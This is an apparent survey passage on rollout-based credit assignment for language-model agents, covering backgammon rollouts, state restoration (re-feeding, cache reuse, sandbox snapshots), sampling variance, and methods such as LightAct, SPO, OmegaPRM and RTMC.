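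A typical position had about 20 legal moves, and the best ones often differed by only about 0.01 points, so separating them took 10,000 or more rollouts per move. The program saved work by dropping moves that were clearly worse than the leader or practically equal to it, but choosing a single move still required about a million decisions by the base player.

One simple neural network lost an average of 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program. When it chose its moves by rollouts, with the same network playing out the simulated games, it lost only 0.01. Rollouts helped even a player that moved at random, reducing its average loss per move from 0.330 points to 0.131.

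TD-Gammon's own network was too slow to play every rollout to the end, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped each one after a few steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. These truncated rollouts ran at least ten times faster and cut the network's loss per move from 0.0120 to 0.0018. Tesauro and Galperin are somewhat suspicious of the 0.0018 figure because the same network had produced the reference values for grading the moves.

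In control theory, rollouts became a way to improve any existing decision rule. Bertsekas and Castanon (1998), in *Rollout Algorithms for Stochastic Scheduling Problems*, applied them to problems such as choosing the order of questions in a quiz that ends at the first wrong answer. They credit Tesauro with the name "rollout", although Tesauro and Galperin present it as an ordinary backgammon term.

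Bertsekas (2019) describes the standard rollout algorithm in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*. At each state, the algorithm estimates $Q$ for every available action under a base policy and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as the base policy from every state. Each action it picks is at least as good as the base policy's average, even if the base policy makes every later choice, and choosing later actions the same way can only help. The coding agent succeeds 55% of the time by default, but if it ran accurate rollouts before choosing, it would always test first and succeed 80% of the time.

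Bertsekas's survey *Rollout Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (2010) gives an example of how much computation rollouts add. The task is to find an open path through a tree with $N$ levels in which some branches are blocked. Adding rollouts to a simple greedy rule multiplies its chance of finding a path by a factor proportional to $N$ and increases the computation by a similar factor.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) brought rollouts to policy-gradient training. The ordinary version of its method estimated each action's value from the return of the episode in which it occurred. A second version, "vine", picked states along several recorded episodes, tried several actions from each state, and ran a short rollout after every action. Rollouts from the same state used the same random numbers, so that shared luck would cancel when the actions were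 compared.

The vine version estimates advantages much more accurately from the same number of action values, but it needs far more simulation and an environment that can return to any state. In the experiments, both versions learned to control simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots. On seven Atari games, the vine version scored higher on two, including 7,732 against 1,973 on Q\*bert, and lower on four. With only one run per game, these results don't clearly show which version is better.

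Resetting to arbitrary states was the larger obstacle. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that typical reinforcement-learning environments rarely allow it, and that Gym, a standard software interface for them, permits resets only to the starting state. For a model that only writes text, resetting just requires feeding the partial text back in.

### How rollouts differ from tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go, also simulates the future from the current state. In plain rollouts, every simulation starts at the same point and follows the same policy, and none affects another. Tree search instead builds a tree of the positions it has examined. It repeatedly goes down the tree to a promising position, adds a new position below it, evaluates the new position, and updates the average value of each position along the path. A common version, UCT, divides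 its simulations between moves that have done well and moves it has rarely tried.

As the search goes on, more simulations pass through good moves, so the averages increasingly reflect how well a player would do if it searched before acting. This helps in choosing a move, but it can distort credit. Suppose some of the coding agent's failures after testing happen because it ignores a failed test. Tree search would learn to avoid that mistake and might value testing first at 0.9, but the agent, which doesn't search, would still succeed only 80% of the time. The continuations have to include the agent's usual mistakes to measure what an action is worth to it.

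### Learning from rollouts in a tile puzzle

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Move?*, used plain rollouts to train small models to play video games from images and text. Their system, LightAct, learned only from 2048, a game in which the player slides numbered tiles up, down, left or right to merge equal ones. They then tested the models on GameWorld, a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 browser games.

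An untrained model first played 2048 for up to 10,000 decisions, and the system saved up to 1,024 different boards. To reach a wider range of boards, the model followed a short guide it had written from its earlier games. Boards with at least 500 points made up 19.4% of those saved with the guide and 1.3% of those saved without it.

For each saved board, LightAct restored both the game, from a snapshot, and the recent screenshots and moves in the model's prompt. It forced each of the four moves in turn, then let a frozen copy of the untrained model make up to nine more decisions, for a horizon of ten. It ran four of these rollouts per move and averaged the points gained. That makes 16 rollouts per board, or up to about 147,000 decisions by the model for 1,024 boards.

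On one of these boards, sliding left and sliding right each gained 24 points immediately, so immediate points could not distinguish the two moves. Over the four rollouts, sliding right gained an average of 144 points and sliding left gained 67.

LightAct then converted the values for each board into rewards between 0 and 1:

$$r(a) = \frac{\hat{Q}(s,a) - \min_b \hat{Q}(s,b)}{\max_b \hat{Q}(s,b) - \min_b \hat{Q}(s,b)}$$

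Sliding right was the best move and got 1. Sliding left got 0.33, which implies that the worst move gained about 29 points. If all four values were equal, every move got 0.

These rewards compare each move with the worst one, but GRPO training compared the reward for each of five responses to a board with the mean reward of all five. If three responses slid left and two slid right, for example, the mean reward would be 0.60, so sliding right would get positive credit and sliding left would get negative credit.

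Training used only the stored boards and rewards. The rewards therefore still measured each move's value under the original model, even as the trained model changed. The trained model needs no rollouts when it plays. In 1996, Tesauro and Galperin had already proposed training a player on its rollout results.

The table gives the GameWorld results with GRPO. Progress measures how far a model got towards each task's target.

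| Model size (parameters) | Progress before | Progress after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 13.3% | 36.9% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| 4 billion | 11.3% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 17.6% |
| 9 billion | 28.8% | 41.8% | 10.0% | 18.4% |

Novice human players made 64.1% progress and succeeded at 55.3% of the tasks. Two other training methods, given the same rewards, also improved all three models.

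Better judgment about moves probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. On running games, training on the tile puzzle raised the 4-billion-parameter model's progress from 8.2% to 49.7%. Before training, it had done much worse than the 2-billion-parameter model, which made 28.4% progress. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to issue valid commands and to stop repeating moves that do nothing. The rewards encouraged both, since an invalid command earned 0. Yang and colleagues varied the training method, the source game and the use of the guide, but they didn't train a model on the immediate points from the same boards, which would have shown how much the rollouts added.

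Converting the estimated values to rewards also magnifies chance differences. If all four moves are equally good, their four-rollout averages will usually differ, and the move with the highest average gets a reward of 1 while the lowest gets 0. The rewards are therefore biased even though the estimated values are unbiased.

Tesauro and Galperin ended each truncated rollout with an estimate of the value of the position reached, whereas LightAct stops counting points after ten decisions. Its values are unbiased estimates of the points gained within that horizon, not over the whole game. A move that keeps the board open for a large merge 20 moves later gets no credit for that merge, and can be ranked below one that gains a few points immediately.

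## Reconstructing the moment of decision

Rollouts estimate the value of the original decision only if they start from the state in which the agent made it. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on rollouts that branch from saved states. Its proof that the resulting credit is unbiased explicitly assumes "snapshot fidelity", meaning that after a restore, each action leads to each possible next state with the same probability as before.

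Events in a rollout can differ from those in the original episode. If traffic to the coding agent's web service varies by chance, each rollout should get fresh traffic from the same distribution.

Zhang distinguishes three ways of returning to a decision point: giving the model the text up to that point again, resuming the model's stored internal computation, and restoring a saved copy of the external environment.

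### Feeding the text back in

For every token it processes, a language model computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, stores them in a key-value cache in memory. Re-feeding the text to the model rebuilds this cache. This is fast because the engine can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel, and the experimenter has to store only the text. VinePPO uses this method for its rollouts.

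With exact arithmetic, an ordinary model would end up with the same cache. But computers round, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 gives 256 because the format can't represent 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Engines usually add at higher precision, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

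A model's output can vary for the same prompt, mostly because of batching. An engine processes many requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it splits long sums, which can change how they are rounded. Rounding alone doesn't cause the variation. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a graphics processor multiplies the same matrices a thousand times and gets the same bits each time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test in which one prompt, with a prefix of 2,048 tokens, produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials.

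Re-feeding the text also changes how the engine splits the sums, because it now processes the text in large blocks, whereas the model originally generated it one token at a time. This slightly shifts the next-token probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

With some newer model designs, re-feeding the text introduces more than rounding errors. In the design that *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes, the computation for each generated token also uses an internal result from the previous token, which doesn't appear in the text, so ordinary re-feeding cannot rebuild the cache. Recomputing the text one token at a time can rebuild it, but this is slow. In a test on four solutions averaging 420 tokens, three or four parallel passes over the text came close to rebuilding it.

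### Resuming the stored computation

The alternative is to keep the original cache and continue from it, which gives the model the same numbers it had when it made the choice but takes up memory. Some engines, including the widely used vLLM, can already reuse a cache while they are running if it is still in memory and a new request begins with the same text. Keeping the cache after the engine shuts down takes extra software.

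Even this doesn't restore the state perfectly. vLLM reuses the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so it recomputes any tokens after the last full block. The continuations still run in batches of varying size, and the random numbers that pick each token need their own seeds.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much the choice between resuming and re-feeding affects credit. A model wrote eight solutions to each school mathematics problem from a test set called GSM8K. Matteson then looked for close choices, tokens where the model's first choice was less than about 2.7 times as likely as its second. The credit for such a token was the success rate of continuations that kept it minus the success rate of continuations that began with the best alternative. In the main runs, each success rate came from four continuations, so the credit estimates moved in steps of 0.25.

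Matteson estimated every credit three times:

1. The resumed pass started the continuations from the stored cache. In the runs that logged cache use, the engine reused the cache at all 3,829 decision points.
2. The repeat pass submitted exactly the same requests again.
3. The re-fed pass cleared the cache first, so the engine had to rebuild it from the text.

All three passes used the same random seeds. The repeat shows how often two nominally identical measurements disagree. Re-feeding adds error only if its estimates disagree with those of the resumed pass more often than that. Two estimates disagreed if their signs differed, with zero counted as a third sign. The comparison left out decision points where all three estimates were zero.

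| Model and continuations per side | Re-fed pass disagrees | Repeat pass disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1, always taking the likeliest token | 40.2% | 13.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, trained with GRPO, 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% |

Re-feeding changed the estimate more often than an identical repeat did, by 14 to 28 percentage points. Identical repeats also disagreed on 9 to 23% of the estimates, so a single measurement of one token's credit is unreliable on a standard engine, whichever method the experimenter uses to return to the moment of decision.

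The counting rule widens the gap somewhat. If re-feeding gives a nonzero estimate where the other two passes gave zero, that decision point is added to the sample and counts as a disagreement. This happened at 77 of the 636 points in the main runs, compared with 18 for the repeat. Counting only points where the resumed pass gave a nonzero estimate, the gap was 7 to 21 percentage points.

Most of the changes were small. Credit switched between positive and negative in 0.5 to 6.2% of estimates after re-feeding and in 0 to 5.9% after a repeat. The other changes were to or from zero, which can happen when a single continuation changes its result. The changes also nearly cancelled out, with an average shift of −0.011 in the main runs (95% confidence interval −0.029 to +0.006). Methods that average credit over many tokens are therefore largely unaffected.

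Re-feeding can change the results of methods that select individual tokens. Some training methods look for "critical tokens", those with a large effect on the outcome, and train only on them. Matteson imitated this by selecting every token whose credit was at least 0.5 or at most -0.5, and measured the overlap between two passes as the number of tokens both selected divided by the number either selected. In the main runs, the overlap with the resumed pass was 0.68 for re-feeding and 0.84 for the repeat. For Phi-4-mini, it was 0.34 and 0.63. Every disagreement involved an estimate within one step of the threshold, and with 16 continuations per side the overlap after re-feeding rose to 0.90.

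To test whether rounding was the cause, Matteson reran ten of the problems with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. All three passes then gave identical estimates at all 395 decision points and selected the same tokens. LMSYS found that its own version of these kernels slowed the engine by about 34% on average, and it cites a 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines Lab's original.

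The percentages apply only to nearly undecided tokens, on one set of problems, with one version of vLLM and one type of processor. Matteson never compared two re-fed passes with each other, so the results don't show how consistent re-feeding is with itself. Clearing the cache also changed the make-up of the batches, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Matteson develops a tool for saving models' internal state, which gives him an interest in the problem, but he recommends batch-invariant kernels ahead of saved state.

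Sampling error is larger than any of these effects. Suppose two tokens are equally good, and continuations from each succeed 80% of the time. By a similar calculation, two estimates of the difference in their success rates, each made with four continuations per token and fresh random numbers, would disagree in sign about three times in four. Re-fed text is good enough for most averages over many rollouts but unreliable for claims about one particular token.

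### Restoring files, processes and services

Neither method restores anything outside the model. If the coding agent installed a package earlier and someone re-feeds its transcript in a fresh sandbox (an isolated environment for running its commands), the model will continue as if the package were still installed.

One way to return to an earlier state is to start again and repeat every action that led to it. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares the time this takes with the time needed to restore a snapshot, for agents that operate apps through the screen. Repeating ten actions took 15.7 seconds in a simulated phone and 11.3 seconds in a second set of simulated apps, while restoring a snapshot took about 3 seconds in both. Repeating the actions can also lead to a different state, for example when a page loads late and a click lands on the wrong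 button.

A snapshot has to capture files and running processes at the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that restoring only the files leaves a running process holding the contents of files that no longer exist, and restoring only the process leaves it working on files that have changed since. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes the same problem with an agent that uses Python to work on a database. Branching only the database leaves Python with outdated information about it, while branching only Python lets one branch's updates leak into the others.

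Dong and colleagues measured the cost of several methods on agents that search for fixes to real software bugs:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, restart the agent and repeat its actions | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox (snapshot of a whole virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B (snapshot of a whole virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

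Eight rollouts from each turn of a 100-turn episode require 800 restores. Running these restores one after another would take over three hours by repeating the earlier actions, about six minutes with E2B and less than two seconds with DeltaBox.

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. A typical step altered about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and puts an empty layer on top, so going back only requires switching layers. It keeps a frozen copy of the processes in memory and clones that copy. It saves while the model is generating its next action, so saving doesn't delay the agent.

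Nobody can fully verify a snapshot. Chai and colleagues compare what the agent sees and the task's score before and after a restore. They warn that passing these checks doesn't prove that the whole state is the same, or that the environment will behave the same way afterward if it depends on outside services or on events that arrive at unpredictable times.

Outside services are the hardest part to reconstruct, because a snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't include them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) handles some of them with compensating actions, which undo earlier changes. Before the agent changes a database, the system saves the rows the agent is about to alter, and afterwards it records which rows the change affected. To go back, it undoes the changes from latest to earliest, restoring the old rows and deleting the new ones. It refuses any request that it cannot undo, and it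 assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime.

Undoing changes works for one rollout at a time. Parallel rollouts would alter each other's data, so Planarian blocks copies of the sandbox from using a service that offers only undo. Rollouts can use a service in parallel only if it supports separate branches, as a few databases do.

Planarian also deliberately keeps the agent's transcript when it restores the environment, and adds notes on what earlier attempts did. This helps an agent finish its task, but it would spoil a credit estimate, because the agent would know things it didn't know when it made the decision.

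The snapshot should include other agents' transcripts and memories if they can affect the outcome, although C3, a method for teams of language models, assumes that text alone is enough. A public website that has changed, or a person with goals of their own, can't be restored to an earlier state, so rollouts have to use a simulation instead.

### Why text alone may not settle the sign

Zhang proves two results about when a comparison between actions has a definite answer. Let $a$ be the action taken and $a'$ an alternative drawn from a stated distribution $q$. The quantity of interest is the average difference in reward:

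$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \;\big|\; \text{same starting state},\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\big]$$

Here $\rho$ covers everything after the action: the continuation policy, the horizon, the scoring and the treatment of chance events. Zhang shows that the average difference across rollouts is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if the rollouts for both actions start from the same restored state, both actions are possible there, and both are evaluated under the same $\rho$. Using the same random numbers for both actions can change the estimate's variance but not its expected value.

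The choice of $q$ determines whether $\Delta$ is the advantage or the comparison with a named alternative, so a credit of −0.25 means little unless we know both $q$ and $\rho$.

Without a restored state, we have to rely on logged episodes, and Zhang's other result shows that these can fail to determine even the sign of the credit. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin flip determines the action, while the text is always the same and the reward is always 1. Similarly, suppose the coding agent can see a traffic dashboard that the log doesn't record. Half of all days are busy and the rest are quiet. The agent tests first on busy days and deploys immediately on quiet ones, and the service always works.

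Two worlds could produce this log. In world A, an untested service fails under heavy traffic. In world B, an untested service can handle heavy traffic, but the servers shut down early for maintenance on quiet days, so a release delayed by testing fails.

| World and action | Busy day | Quiet day | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, test first | Works (logged) | Works | 100% |
| A, deploy at once | Fails | Works (logged) | 50% |
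| B, test first | Works (logged) | Fails | 50% |
| B, deploy at once | Works | Works (logged) | 100% |

Testing first raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in world A and lowers it by 50 in world B. The logged episodes are the same in both worlds, so no method that uses only the logged text, actions and rewards can distinguish them, however many episodes it has. One rollout would be enough if we restored a quiet day, forced the agent to test first and checked whether the service worked.

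Rollouts from the text alone would have to run in a different environment. In a sandbox that always simulates a quiet day, the two actions would score the same in world A, although testing is much better there on average.

The example depends on the agent reacting to something missing from the log. If the log contains everything the model read, the model's choice depends only on that text and random sampling, so hidden traffic cannot influence it. Comparing logged outcomes after identical text would then give the right average over busy and quiet days, provided the model sometimes takes each action. But long transcripts almost never repeat, so this comparison is rarely possible. An average over all days also isn't the value of the action on the day in question.

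### What a study should report

At a minimum, researchers should report what they restored: the text, the model's cache, the files and processes, or the outside services. Zhang proposes a standard form for this, the CA-ID Card, which also has fields for the alternative action, the continuation policy, the horizon and the scoring. If a critic or another language model predicted the alternative outcome without a rollout, researchers should report that too, because such predictions need to be checked against some real rollouts.

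Rollouts of the same action need different random seeds, or they will be copies of one another. A snapshot of a process includes the current state of its random-number generator, so every rollout may get the same chance events unless the experimenter reseeds the generator. To test whether the replay is reliable, however, the experimenter has to run the same branch twice with the same seeds.

Matteson recommends reporting how often repeated rollouts with the same seeds disagree, which requires one extra batch of rollouts. Suppose 100 rollouts of the untested deployment produce 31 successes, and repeating them with the same seeds produces 24. Something the experimenter doesn't control is still affecting the results, and it could easily produce a difference of 0.05 between the estimated values of two actions.

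If every restore introduces the same error, the repeats will agree but the estimates can still be wrong. A separate check is to execute the logged action from the restored state and compare the agent's next observation with the one in the original log.

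## Random error and how many rollouts are needed

Rollouts from a perfectly restored state still differ by chance. Ten rollouts of the untested deployment, which works 30% of the time, usually produce between one and five successes. The larger this random error is, the more rollouts an estimate needs.

### The error in one value and in a difference

With an outcome reward, each rollout returns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, so the average squared return is also $p$, and the variance of one return is:

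$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[G^2] - \mathbb{E}[G]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Averaging $K$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $K$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Q}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error. It is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $\sqrt{0.25/9} \approx 0.17$ for nine rollouts.

Credit is a difference between two estimates, and the variances of independent estimates add up:

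$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,b)\big) = \frac{p_a(1-p_a) + p_b(1-p_b)}{K}$$

With nine rollouts on each side, the standard error of the difference is 0.24. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 200 rollouts on each side, because halving the error requires four times as many rollouts.

The last column of the table gives the smallest true difference that a standard significance test would detect four times out of five, which is about 2.8 standard errors. All figures assume $p = 0.5$.

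| Rollouts per value | Standard error of one value | Standard error of a difference | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 392 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.10 |

The coding agent's choice is an easy case because the true difference between testing first and deploying at once is 0.5. Nine rollouts of each would almost never rank them in the wrong order. Values near 0 or 1 take fewer rollouts to estimate. If both actions succeed about 95% of the time, 38 rollouts of each are enough to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.05.

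### Most reasoning steps change very little

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran 50 rollouts from every step of small models' solutions to mathematics problems. They measured how much each step changed the probability that the model would reach the solution's original final answer. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only about 2% of steps changed it by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution, a step that rechecked the coordinates of a point raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, while a similarly worded check earlier had no effect.

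With nine rollouts per value, the standard error is 0.24, more than twice the threshold of 0.1. If a solution's success rate stayed at 0.5 through 100 steps, about 12 of those steps would still appear to raise it by at least 0.33, and another 12 would appear to lower it by as much.

Fifty rollouts are still too few to detect a change of 0.1 at a single step, so Du and colleagues pooled rollouts from neighboring steps. They assumed that the probability stays constant for a stretch of steps and then jumps, and used an algorithm to find the jumps. A stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts. They counted a jump only if it was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and they could trace it to one step. In simulations, this procedure found 96% of jumps of 0.3 but about half of jumps of 0.15, so the true share of steps that change the probability by more than 0.1 is probably somewhat higher than 2%.

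Pooling neighbors introduces bias when the probability changes gradually. In simulations where the probability rose evenly over five steps, the procedure attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time.

Training tolerates much noisier estimates, because many of the errors cancel over thousands of steps.

### Neighboring steps share an error

For a model that only writes text, the value after one step is also the value before the next. Experimenters therefore usually estimate it once and use it twice:

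$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_{t+1} = \hat{V}(s_{t+2}) - \hat{V}(s_{t+1})$$

The estimate $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$ is added in the first step's credit and subtracted in the next step's, so an error that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5 at all three states, but lucky rollouts put the middle estimate at 0.7. If the other two estimates are exact, the first step gets +0.2 and looks good, while the next gets −0.2 and looks like a mistake, although neither changed the success rate.

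If all three estimates have the same variance, the correlation between the errors in the two credits is −0.5. The shared errors cancel when the credits are summed over a whole solution, because the sum equals the last value minus the first. Running separate rollouts for each step's two values would remove the correlation, but double the number of rollouts and leave each credit just as noisy.

### Selection makes unbiased estimates biased

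Selecting an estimate because it is high or low makes it biased. Suppose an agent has five equally good actions, each with a success rate of 0.5, and we run eight rollouts of each. The highest of the five estimates averages 0.70, and the lowest averages 0.30. With 20 such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.82.

More rollouts shrink this bias. With 200 rollouts per action, the highest of the five estimates is about 0.54 on average. We can also get an unbiased estimate by running new rollouts of the selected action and discarding the ones used to select it.

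Selecting steps by a threshold also tends to pick those whose credit is overestimated. If we keep only steps with an estimated credit of at least 0.3, a step whose true credit is 0.1 is kept only when its estimate is at least 0.2 too high.

Applying GRPO's normalization to value estimates, as LightAct did, magnifies chance differences. Two actions with estimates of 0.5 and 0.625, a gap of one success in eight rollouts, get scores of −1 and +1. Estimates of 0 and 1 would give the same scores.

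A poorly chosen comparison group also causes bias. Some methods score every step and compare each score with the average at the same step number in other attempts. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu et al., 2026) points out that the attempts have usually reached different states by then. If one coding agent found the bug before turn 10 and another didn't, the difference between their scores at that turn mostly reflects how far each had got, not how good its tenth action was.

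The faithful alternative is to sample several actions from every state. With eight attempts of 50 turns each and seven extra continuations per turn, this takes 2,800 extra rollouts for one task. The methods below try to get more information from fewer rollouts.

### Using the same random numbers for both actions

Giving two actions the same chance events, as the vine version of Trust Region Policy Optimization did, is called common random numbers. If $X$ and $Y$ are the returns of two paired rollouts, the variance of their difference is:

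$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

The covariance is positive if the two rollouts tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose again that an untested service survives the lightest 30% of traffic days and a tested one survives the lightest 80%. If the two rollouts draw their traffic independently, the variance of the difference is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37. If they use the same traffic, the covariance is 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.06, and the variance falls to 0.37 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.25. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 then takes 100 pairs of rollouts instead of 148.

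Using the same traffic for both actions helps more when their values are similar. If one service survives the 50% of days with the lightest traffic and another survives the lightest 55%, testing both on the same traffic cuts the variance of the difference between their outcomes about tenfold, from 0.50 to 0.05.

Language models can also share random numbers when they sample tokens. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a sampler that adds a random number to each token's log probability and picks the token with the highest sum. Two models that use the same random numbers tend to pick the same token unless their probabilities differ substantially.

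Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared models rather than actions. Two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions in computer science. When the models shared random numbers, the same error took 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and was almost zero for very different ones.

These answers were single letters, and the saving will probably be smaller in long rollouts, because once two texts diverge, the shared numbers apply to unrelated choices. Rounding differences in the inference engine can make the texts diverge sooner.

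The rule for sharing randomness can also be learned. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, trained such rules to minimize the variance of estimated effects and got lower variance than with fixed rules.

Zhang showed that sharing random numbers leaves the average difference unbiased, provided that each action's own rollouts still follow the right probabilities. But sharing can change other results, such as how often one action succeeds when the other fails. The tested service works and the untested one fails on 50% of days with shared traffic, compared with 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs with independent traffic. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that sharing can even change how models rank by such win rates.

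### Giving credit to longer segments

Another way to save rollouts is to estimate fewer values. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cuts each answer into segments, estimates the value at every boundary, and credits each segment with the change in value from its start to its end. In its experiments, four or nine rollouts per boundary were enough for training.

The SPO method has two versions. SPO-chain, the version for short answers, ends a segment after every fifth token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9, because the value is unlikely to change where the model had almost no choice. Only these low-probability tokens receive the segment's credit.

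On GSM8K's school math problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model solved 56.7% after training with SPO-chain and 45.7% after GRPO. Much of this gap comes from restricting credit to uncertain tokens. GRPO reached 53.6% when Guo and colleagues added that restriction, and SPO-chain reached 55.0% without it. Segments of two uncertain tokens worked slightly better than segments of five, and segments of 100 worked much worse.

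For long answers, SPO-tree also reuses the rollouts as training data. It samples six opening segments, continues each in six ways, and completes each of those in six ways, giving 216 answers per problem. A segment's value is the average reward of the answers that continue from it, and its credit is that value minus the average value of the segments sampled from the same point. The 36 answers that continue from an opening segment estimate its value less precisely than 36 independent rollouts would, because groups of six share their second segment.

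The next table gives the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. Both SPO-tree and GRPO used answers of at most about 4,000 tokens in training.

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The advantage nearly disappeared when the model had room for long answers, so SPO-tree probably helped mainly by getting the model to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Training worked slightly better without dividing the credits by their standard deviation.

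Longer segments give less detailed credit. If one step raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.8 and the next lowers it back to 0.5, a segment consisting of both gets zero credit. That is correct for the segment as a whole, but it hides the first step's credit of +0.3 and the second's of −0.3.

### Searching for the first bad step

Sometimes the only question is where a solution first went wrong. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, needed this information to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, finds the first error by binary search:

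1. Take a solution with a wrong final answer and run eight rollouts from its midpoint.
2. If any rollout reaches the right answer, treat the first half as correct and search the second half. If none does, search the first half.
3. Repeat until the remaining part is a single step.

For a solution of 16 steps, this takes four rounds of eight rollouts, or 32 in total, whereas running eight rollouts from every step would take 128. In general, the number of rollouts grows logarithmically with the number of steps rather than linearly.

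With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labeled examples, 75 times as many as the 200,000 from the step-by-step method. Binary search alone saves only about a factor of four at this length, so most of the gain probably comes from storing the rollouts and starting new searches from them.

When Google's Gemini Pro answered each MATH500 problem 64 times, a plain majority vote was right on 67.2% of problems. Weighting the votes by scores from a model trained on OmegaPRM's labels raised this to 69.4%, compared with 67.6% for a model trained on human labels.

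The search does not account for random error in its rollouts. If rollouts from a correct first half succeed only 10% of the time, all eight fail with probability $0.9^8 = 0.43$. The search then looks for an error in that half and never checks the other half. At a success rate of 30%, this probability falls to 6%. The method therefore tends to place errors too early when the problem is hard for the model. Luo and colleagues left out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model, but they acknowledge that the labels remain noisy.

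### Pooling attempts that reach the same state

GRPO already runs several attempts at each task. If two attempts pass through the same state and then act differently, their outcomes can be used to compare the two actions without extra rollouts. The difficulty is recognizing that two attempts reached the same state when their transcripts differ.

*RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes each state of a coding agent by a short signature that lists which parts of which files the agent has viewed, what it has edited and how its tests turned out, regardless of the order in which it worked on the files. RTMC estimates an action's value by averaging the returns of all attempts that took the same kind of action from the same signature. The action's credit is this estimate minus the average return of all attempts with that signature. If $N(s,a)$ attempts match, the variance of the estimated action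 value is the variance of one return divided by $N(s,a)$.

With eight attempts per problem, most signatures occur only once. The action value and the state value are then the same single return, so the credit is zero. To avoid this, RTMC mixes the state value with the success rate of the whole group, as if two more attempts with that average result had passed through the state:

$$\hat{V}'(s) = \frac{n\,\hat{V}(s) + 2\,V_{\text{group}}}{n + 2}$$

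Here $n$ is the number of attempts that reached the state. When half the group succeeded, a step that occurs in only one attempt gets a credit of about 1 − 0.67 = +0.33 if that attempt succeeded and about −0.33 if it failed. At such states the credit again depends almost entirely on the outcome of the agent's own attempt, as in GRPO.

Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

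| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| GRPO | 49.0% |
| GRPO with small rewards for individual steps | 50.4% |
| RTMC without the group average, with the same step rewards | 49.7% |
| RTMC, with the same step rewards | 52.2% |

RTMC solved nine more of the 500 problems than GRPO with the same step rewards. Pooling without the group average did worse than GRPO with step rewards, so the matched states alone didn't supply enough information. For each trained model, Wang and colleagues reported the highest score among its saved versions.

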